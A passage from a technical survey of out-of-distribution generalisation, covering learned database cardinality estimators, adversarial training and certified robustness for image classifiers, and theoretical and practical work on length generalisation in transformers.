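For joins, GRASP relies on composition, which means estimating new combinations from known parts. Each table has one model for its row count and another for how those rows are distributed over the join keys. Suppose the conditions leave two rows in table A, one with key 1 and one with key 2, and three rows in table B, two with key 1 and one with key 2. The join has $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$ rows. In general, the estimate is

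$$\hat c_{A \bowtie B} = \hat c_A\, \hat c_B\, (v_A \cdot v_B)$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ describe the key distributions, here $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(2/3, 1/3)$. If a third table contributes three rows, all with key 1, the three-way join has $1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$ rows. GRASP can calculate this even if no training query joined all three tables. Real keys can have millions of values, so GRASP learns shorter lists of 100 to 3,000 numbers whose products approximate the true ones. Nothing forces these products to respect the ordering rule, so the guarantee does not extend to joins.

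The next table gives 95th-percentile q-errors for join templates included in training and for those left out. CEB-IMDb-full, a film database benchmark, has 3,219 possible templates, and training covered 10% of them.

| Estimator | DSB, seen / unseen | CEB-IMDb-full, seen / unseen | ByteDance, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 9.6 / 8.1 | 1,000,000 / 702 | 1,000,000 / 184 |
| MSCN with data samples | 2.3 / 5,533 | 3.4 / 328 | 3.2 / 1,251 |
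| MSCN without data | 5.3 / 2,000,000 | 7.1 / 663 | 4.0 / 1,865 |
| GRASP | 8.7 / 15 | 9.4 / 23 | 4.2 / 149 |

PostgreSQL does not train on queries, and its errors are larger on the "seen" templates because those include the largest joins. GRASP was somewhat less accurate than MSCN on familiar joins and far more accurate on unfamiliar ones. On CEB-IMDb-full, its plans took 135% as long as plans based on true counts, compared with 176% for PostgreSQL and 930% for MSCN with data samples. Composition probably contributes more to this result than monotonicity, because GRASP uses splines only for tables with range conditions. The benchmark also includes text patterns and lists of values, for which GRASP uses MSCN as the model of each table.

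Wu and colleagues give no parameter count, but every model they trained used less than 10% of a 32-gigabyte GPU's memory. Training GRASP took less than three hours on CEB-IMDb-full and about four minutes on DSB. A query that joins 16 tables has 6,092 parts whose size the optimiser needs, but GRASP runs only 32 small models and combines their outputs. This takes less than half a second on a GPU.

ByteDance's data usually stay the same for about a week, so Wu and colleagues retrain GRASP weekly on the latest queries. The ordering rule still holds when the data change, but it gives no information about how many new rows match a condition.

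The results for CardOOD and GRASP are not comparable. Neither system appears in the other's experiments, and although both groups used the DSB benchmark, they used different queries, and Li and colleagues gave their network PostgreSQL's estimates as extra inputs. The two approaches could in principle be combined, because CardOOD's training methods work with any query-driven neural network.

### A language model as the estimator

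In *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model with no built-in ordering rule. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write the row count one digit at a time. Its prompt contains the query, basic statistics about the columns and the estimates of other systems, usually PostgreSQL and PRICE, an estimator pretrained on many databases. If the model's estimate differs too much from the others, the program prompts the model for a new one.

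In one test, the training queries for a film database had fewer than three joins and the test queries had more than three. Some versions of Llama trained on queries from 26 other databases first. For one of these versions, Liu and colleagues added generated queries that were more complex than the rest but still simpler than the test queries.

| Estimator | Median q-error | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
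|---|---|---|---|
| PRICE | 11.9 | 857 | 10,673 |
| Llama, target database only | 9.2 | 324 | 2,582 |
| Llama, 26 other databases first | 9.1 | 316 | 7,165 |
| Llama, same with more complex queries | 9.0 | 303 | 2,439 |

Training on simple queries from other databases made the worst errors larger, and adding more complex queries reversed this. The type of extra training data also mattered in a test with changing data. Liu and colleagues started with two thirds of a database's records, then inserted, updated and deleted rows. When most changes were insertions, the 95th-percentile q-error was 17.3 without the extra databases, 23.3 when the extra training data included no such changes, and 15.8 when it did. ALECE, an estimator designed for changing data, had a q-error of 21.6.

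Llama also worked on databases for which it had no training queries. On the film database, its 90th-percentile q-error was 6.2, compared with 19.0 for PostgreSQL and 60.3 for PRICE without training on that database. PRICE did better on a genetics database, with 5.3 against Llama's 8.5.

Much of this accuracy depends on the other estimators. Removing their answers from the prompt, which also disables the retries, raised the 90th-percentile q-error on one benchmark from 5.8 to about 11,000. The model also requires a lot of computation. Training on the 26 databases took almost 12 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and adapting the model to a new database took about another hour. For some workloads, estimation took more time than the better plans saved. Liu and colleagues therefore used Llama only for the roughly 25% to 35% of query parts that PostgreSQL predicted would be slow, which cut the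 estimation time by about two thirds.

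## Images altered to cause errors

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too slight for people to see, that makes a predictor give a wrong answer. An attacker can search for the small change to an image that does the most damage, whereas nobody designs a warmer climate or a new database query to mislead a predictor. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. Good results on images with random noise are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

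To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Researchers measure a perturbation $\delta$ of these numbers in two main ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the size of the change across the whole image, so an attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it in a few pixels.

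The two limits allow different attacks. A photo in CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, about four times the common $\ell_2$ limit of 108/255 (0.42). But that $\ell_2$ limit allows a single number to change by 108/255, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Accuracy under one measure therefore cannot be compared with accuracy under the other.

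### Training on the worst examples

Adversarial training is augmentation in which the program looks for the most harmful copy of each image instead of drawing one at random:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The label $y$ stays the same because so small a change should not alter what the picture shows. Hounie and colleagues had to search for bad transformations by sampling, but here the program can follow the gradient of the loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the standard method is projected gradient descent:

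1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each number in the image rose slightly.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the network on the resulting image.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten steps within a limit of 8/255 for its standard baselines. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the final weight update. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, therefore count 11 forward-backward passes for ten-step training, compared with one for ordinary training. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each starts where the last one ended. In timings from *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via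 Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), going through the training data once took about 13 seconds with three steps and 110 seconds with forty.

A single large step needs only two passes, but it can fail badly. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photos in 200 classes, Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with one-step attacks. It correctly classified 88% of images altered by the same attack, 37% of unaltered images and almost none of those altered by a ten-step attack. After training, the network's loss was low at the exact distance the fixed step reached, but still high between the original image and that point.

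The proposed remedy, SORA, varies the step size at random and adapts its range during training. It reached 45.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 15.4% under a strong attack, about as good as two-step training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA was less accurate than ten-step training under attack (35.5% against 50.7%) but more accurate on unaltered images (84.9% against 77.6%).

Even with many steps, gradient steps may miss the most harmful perturbation. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and guarantees nothing. Tests have the same weakness. According to Brau and colleagues, many defences looked effective until somebody found a stronger or better-tuned attack. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, put the relation as follows:

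$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack-tested accuracy}$$

Attacks can miss errors that exist, and proof methods can fail to certify images that are not vulnerable.

### The loss of accuracy on unaltered images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points.

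| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same network, ordinary training | Gap to best ordinary model | Highest attack-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.9 | −12.0 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −4.0 | −7.7 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −14.0 | −29.5 | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 | 62.1% |

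The same-network gaps cover the 90 models where Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture. For another 94, Bunzel used a related network as a stand-in, and some stand-ins look wrong. The one for the most robust CIFAR-100 model is listed at 95.34%, which is that network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even the exact matches are imperfect, because the ordinary and adversarial versions may have been trained with different settings or amounts of data. The gap to the best ordinary model also includes differences between architectures.

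The leading models lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the easiest dataset. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $\ell_\infty$ limit has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are still 21 points behind on average. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### From a margin to a radius

The architectural constraint for this problem limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so a small change to the image can change the output only a little.

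The bound comes from the layers. A linear layer turns $x$ into $Wx + b$. If its input moves by $\delta$, its output moves by $W\delta$, whose length is at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|_2$. Here $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Common steps between linear layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, never increase a distance. For a network with $K$ linear layers in a row, the Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore satisfies

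$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_K\|$$

The network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. Call the gap between the two highest scores the margin, $M$. If the image moves by $\delta$, the list of scores moves by some $v$ with $\|v\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The gap between any two scores then shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_2$, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The label cannot change as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 < M$, so it is safe within the radius

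$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Suppose a network with $L = 1$ gives a photo a score of 2.1 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.6 and the radius is $0.6/1.414 \approx 0.424$, just above 108/255. If the only known bound were $L \le 100$, the same margin would give a radius of 0.0042, enough to protect against a change of one step in one number.

A large margin alone therefore does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, and the guarantee holds for any image from any source. However, it proves only that the label is stable, so if the network labels an image of a cat as a dog, it is guaranteed to give slightly altered versions of the image the same wrong label.

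Limiting $L$ produces large margins only with suitable training. One common loss penalises the network for any image whose correct class leads by less than $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$, the margin needed to certify robustness within radius $\epsilon$. With losses based on predicted probabilities, tightening the limit on $L$ favours robustness over accuracy.

Chiron and colleagues choose the limit automatically. After each pass through the training data, they find the number $T$ such that dividing the scores by $T$ makes the network's confidence match its accuracy on held-out images. They then divide $L$ by $T$, which tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if underconfident. This gives well-calibrated confidence, but a user who needs more robustness may prefer a different limit.

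### Orthogonal weights

The product of the layers' bounds can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Take two layers with the matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each layer can double the length of a vector, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer halves whatever the first doubles, so together they leave every vector unchanged and the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would make the bound about a million times too large and every certified radius computed from it about a million times too small.

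Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch makes the product bound 1, but directions that a layer shrinks keep shrinking in later layers. If each of 32 layers reduces a useful difference between two images to 90% of its size, only about 3% of it remains after the last layer, and the margin shrinks accordingly.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they preserve lengths. If $W$ is orthogonal, $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix $I$, so $\|Wx\|_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|_2^2$. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for these layers at any depth.

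Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weights. A soft penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and $I$ brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality. A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, but the program then has to evaluate the formula throughout training. Training can also start with orthogonal matrices and use updates that keep them orthogonal.

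Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the third option for networks with up to two billion parameters. Ordinary training adds a small matrix to the weights, which would break the orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies by one instead:

$$W \leftarrow W \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A$$

The program calculates $A$ from the gradient and the learning rate. Because $A^\top = -A$, the transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal. In two dimensions, $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by a small angle.

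Calculating the exponential of a large matrix exactly would take too long. Since each step is small, LipNeXt usually uses only the first three terms of the series, $I + A + \frac{1}{2}A^2$, and adds one or two more for larger steps. The errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Leaving out this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 42.0%.

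The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which convolution normally does. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes its channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them one place in each of four directions, and reverses the mixing. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

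Standard transformers cannot use this method, because their attention step multiplies parts of the input by one another and so has no fixed Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

The next table compares the results of LipNeXt and BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three $\ell_2$ radii. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model.

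| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
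| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When LipNeXt was trained without synthetic images, making it four times larger lowered its certified accuracy at the largest radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic images to the 256-million-parameter network's training data raised that accuracy by 11.6 points. When both networks were trained with synthetic images, replacing BRONet with a LipNeXt nearly four times its size added only 0.4 points. The architectural constraint makes it possible to prove robustness, but much of the improvement in certified accuracy at this radius came from more data.

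On ImageNet, a dataset of photos in 1,000 classes, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 1. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. A separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255, reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, using 86 million parameters and synthetic images, was close behind at that radius, with 52.3% and 40.7%.

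Larger models still do better at radius 1. In a test on 400 of the classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers added less than one percentage point.

Computing time is again lower than parameter counts suggest. On eight GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt uses simpler operations and works with lower-precision numbers, which the hardware processes faster.

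Clean accuracy does not depend on a distance measure, so it can be compared directly. LipNeXt reaches 92.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 93.6% of the most robust $\ell_\infty$ model in VanillaBench. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0%, far below the 78.8% of the most robust adversarially trained model in VanillaBench.

Under the $\ell_2$ measure on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model had an attack-tested accuracy of 87.3% at radius 0.5, and LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42. These figures do not show which model is more robust, because attack-tested accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at its radius lies between 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%.

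### Training for a later proof

A program called a verifier can also certify an ordinary network by proving, image by image, that no permitted perturbation changes the label. Adversarially trained networks are usually too complicated for this. Certified training makes the proofs easier by penalising an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The usual bound comes from interval arithmetic. Each number in the image becomes an interval from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and the program works out an interval for every value inside the network. A linear layer moves the centre $\mu$ and half-width $s$ of the intervals as follows:

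$$\mu \to W\mu + b, \qquad s \to |W|\,s$$

Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The bound is valid but loose. If two inputs can each vary by 0.1, the quantities $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can each vary by 0.2. Their sum is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to vary by 0.4 because it treats the two as independent. Training on this bound alone gives networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate.

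Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combined the bound with augmentation. They first trained a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" with the same architecture then learned to give an attacked image the same class probabilities $P$ that the teacher gave the original. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{interval}}$$

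where KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and $\ell_{\text{interval}}$ is the loss calculated from the intervals. Lowering $\alpha$ raises clean and attack-tested accuracy. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but collapses once $\alpha$ is too small.

The table compares teacher and student under $\ell_\infty$ limits. It includes SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 for $\ell_\infty$ distances.

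| Dataset and limit | Model | Clean | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| | SortNet | 67.7% | not given | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| | SortNet | 54.8% | not given | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
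| | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| | SortNet | 25.7% | not given | 18.2% |

The zeros are rough estimates because Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them. For the students, the two bounds are close together. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 65.1% and 68.4%.

The student lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and nearly 20 points at 8/255, so the loss from provability grows with the limit. SortNet did better than the student only at 8/255. The teacher made a modest difference, since the best earlier method that combined attacks and intervals without a teacher had certified 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

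### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate to almost any classifier without examining its weights. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This resembles test-time averaging over rotations, but with noise in place of a group. Two images that are close together produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the share of votes for a class cannot change abruptly between them. If the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, the standard certificate, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives a safe $\ell_2$ radius of

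$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the program estimates a safe lower limit from the votes. The method needs many copies because more votes allow a higher limit. Suppose every vote goes to the same class and the certificate should hold with 99.9% confidence. With 100 copies, the lower limit is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.9.

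*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photos with up to 100,000 copies of each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per photo. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of the method therefore cover no more than 1,000 images, and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate may be too high for some security uses. A Lipschitz network needs only one run per image, and its certificate does not depend on chance.

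Smoothing also depends on augmentation, because an ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. Training the classifier on noisy copies helps, but can lower its accuracy on clean images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid noisy training and replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the classifier's output probabilities, which cut the computation per image almost tenfold.

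*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing, despite its drawbacks, has so far scaled better to large datasets and models than verifiers and achieved higher certified accuracy.

### Changes outside the chosen limit

Every method in this section starts from a set of permitted perturbations, and harmless changes can easily fall outside it. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 photo by two steps out of 255 is a change of $\ell_2$ length $\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.43$. People would not notice it, but a certificate with radius $108/255 \approx 0.42$ does not cover it. The network may well classify the brighter photo correctly, as it may a blurred photo or one from a new camera, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

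Attackers can also make visible changes that leave the object recognisable, such as adding semi-transparent geometric patterns or altering the colours or artistic style. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on such changes and measured how often they made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. The lowest average rate was 10.3%, for the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rate 13.4 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in training data with a rate 3.2 points lower. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects.

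Zimmerli and colleagues then trained three copies of a standard network, ResNet50, on ImageNet photos, half of which were overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who classified photos under one of the most harmful patterns stayed above 93% accuracy even at its highest opacity.

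## Longer sequences and new combinations of known parts

A certified radius protects inputs that differ slightly from familiar ones. In arithmetic and language, models often receive inputs that are far from every training example but follow exactly the same rule. The input may be longer, as when a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits must add 60-digit numbers, or it may combine familiar parts in a new way.

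SCAN, a test from 2018, measures whether a model can handle new combinations of known parts. Its inputs are commands in a tiny artificial English, and the correct outputs are sequences of actions. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) gives the example "jump twice and walk right", which becomes JUMP JUMP RTURN WALK. In one version of SCAN, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself and "twice" only with other verbs. The model then has to carry out "jump twice".

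### Varying lengths, positions and steps

Larger models do not solve the length problem by themselves. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums and could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits did carry over to 60, but adding more examples made little difference beyond a certain amount. According to *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on addition drops suddenly from near-perfect to guessing, and earlier remedies extended the range to at most two or three times the training length. Yang and colleagues also mention easier tasks, on which transformers trained on lengths up to 40 coped with lengths of 500, though accuracy always fell eventually.

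Part of the difficulty is how a transformer represents order. Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so each symbol needs a label for its position. If no training number has a 25th digit, training never adjusts the label for position 25. Augmentation can address this and related problems in several ways:

- Mixed lengths. If every training sum has 15 digits, a network can tie its method to that length, for instance by looking for the last digit at a fixed position. Shorter and longer sums make that method fail during training.
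- Random position offsets. The program starts counting at a random number, so the first digit of a short sum might have position 37. Short examples then train the labels that long inputs will need.
- Written-out steps. The training answer includes the intermediate results, such as the carry at each digit, so each new symbol depends on only a few earlier ones.

A program can label longer sums with almost no computation, but a network needs a lot of computation to process them, because ordinary attention compares every pair of symbols. Writing out the steps makes the text longer still. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model that regularly summarises its steps and continues from the summary. On Sudoku puzzles, each segment between summaries stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning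 varied by orders of magnitude. This is easier than true length generalisation, because the network never has to process an unfamiliar length.

Longer training can also worsen performance on long inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), language models with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did best on such inputs after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then deteriorated. Without weight decay, the best result on a long-context test was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but accuracy had nearly halved by the end of training. Dropout greatly reduced this decline.

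### One step for every digit

The alternative is to restrict the model to a computation that works the same way at every length. Binary addition has one. Number the digits from the right, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits at place $i$ and $c_i$ the carry into that place, starting from $c_0 = 0$. Then

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 2, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

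For 1011 + 0110, the four steps give the digits 1, 0, 0, 0 and a final carry of 1, so the answer is 10001.

Suppose a model adds binary numbers by applying the same function at every place and passing only the carry to the next. The function's input is two digits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs, all of which occur in sums of two-digit numbers. If the function is right for all eight, the model adds numbers of any length correctly.

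Neural networks only approximate this design. Recurrent networks apply the same function to each symbol in turn, and looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, so neither needs more parameters for a longer input. But they pass on a long list of real numbers rather than one bit, so small errors can accumulate, and a looped transformer also needs a rule for when to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains looped transformers on sums of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on up to 60. Ordinary transformers do poorly on this test unless the input includes hints about which digits belong together.

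Position encodings restrict the model less. ALiBi reduces the attention between two symbols in proportion to their distance, so it treats a pair the same way wherever it occurs in the sequence. Abacus labels each digit by its place within its own number, so the digits to be added share a label. Neither guarantees correct answers at every length, but *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) lists both among the designs that improve length generalisation.

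### When a training length is long enough

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how long the training examples must be if everything else is ideal. Their learner receives the correct yes-or-no label for every string of 0s and 1s up to length $N$ and returns the simplest function that fits.

The rule "the string contains an odd number of 1s" agrees with the rule "the string contains a 1" on strings of length 0 and 1. The two first disagree on 11, so training has to include strings of length 2. Both rules can be computed by finite automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. For automata with at most $c$ states, Chen and colleagues proved that training strings up to length $2c-2$ always suffice. Here $c = 2$, so the bound is 2, the same length this example requires.

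For a general class of functions, the necessary length is the longest delay before two different functions disagree:

$$N(c) = \max_{f \ne g} \; \min\{\,|w| : f(w) \ne g(w)\,\}$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over all functions with complexity at most $c$ and $|w|$ is the length of string $w$. Whether anybody can calculate a bound on $N(c)$ depends on whether an algorithm can decide if two descriptions define the same function. If it can, a program can list all pairs up to complexity $c$, discard the identical ones, and search for the first disagreement in each of the rest. Conversely, anyone who knows a bound can decide whether two functions are identical by comparing them on all strings up to that length.

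The next table lists the main results. C-RASP is a small programming language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. It closely matches what some idealised transformers can compute.

| Class of functions | Measure of complexity | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | $c$ states | $2c-2$ |
| Context-free grammars | length of the description | no computable bound |
| C-RASP, one layer | size of constants, $T$ | order of $T^2$ |
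| C-RASP, two layers, restricted | $T$ and number of heads, $K$ | $T^{O(K)}$ |
| C-RASP, two layers, unrestricted | length of the program | no computable bound |
| Transformers with fixed precision | precision, width and depth | exponential |

The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues, who showed that a two-layer C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string solve a system of equations such as $x \cdot y = z$. No algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have a whole-number solution, so none can decide in general whether such a program accepts at least one string. The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. Chen and colleagues' two-layer bound is consistent with this because it covers only restricted programs, which cannot compare a difference between counts with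 a fixed number such as 4.

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially. The rule "at least 1,048,576 copies of the letter a" can be written in about 20 bits, but on all shorter strings it gives the same output as a rule that always outputs "no".

Length generalisation can still happen without a computable bound, because some finite training length suffices for each function in these classes. Nobody can calculate that length from the function's complexity alone. Izzo and colleagues proved bounds for one- and two-layer transformers with further restrictions. For one layer, their bound includes the sixth power of the number of different symbols, so ten symbols contribute a factor of a million. A smaller class of functions therefore allows shorter training examples, but the existing guarantees for transformers are too loose for an engineer to use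 when choosing a training length.

### Longer strings instead of more strings

Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, published bounds in October 2026 that cover both the number of training strings, $N$, and their maximum length, $K$. For fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, they proved that with high probability the error on random strings with any maximum length of at least $K$ is no more than

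$$\frac{\text{constant}}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big)$$

Here $s$ is the number of different symbols, and $\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. The threshold $C$ depends on the sizes of the networks, and the constant depends on those sizes and on how certain the result has to be.

The proof represents the difference between the trained model and the true function as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The automaton's longest path has at most $C$ steps, and each random symbol moves it forward with probability at least $1/s$. Short strings may end before it reaches a state where the model and the true function differ.

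With two symbols and $C = 10$, $a(10) = 1/1{,}024$ and $a(20) \approx 0.59$, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. With $s$ symbols, lengthening the strings from $C$ to $sC$ reduces the number needed by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. Lengthening them further brings little benefit.

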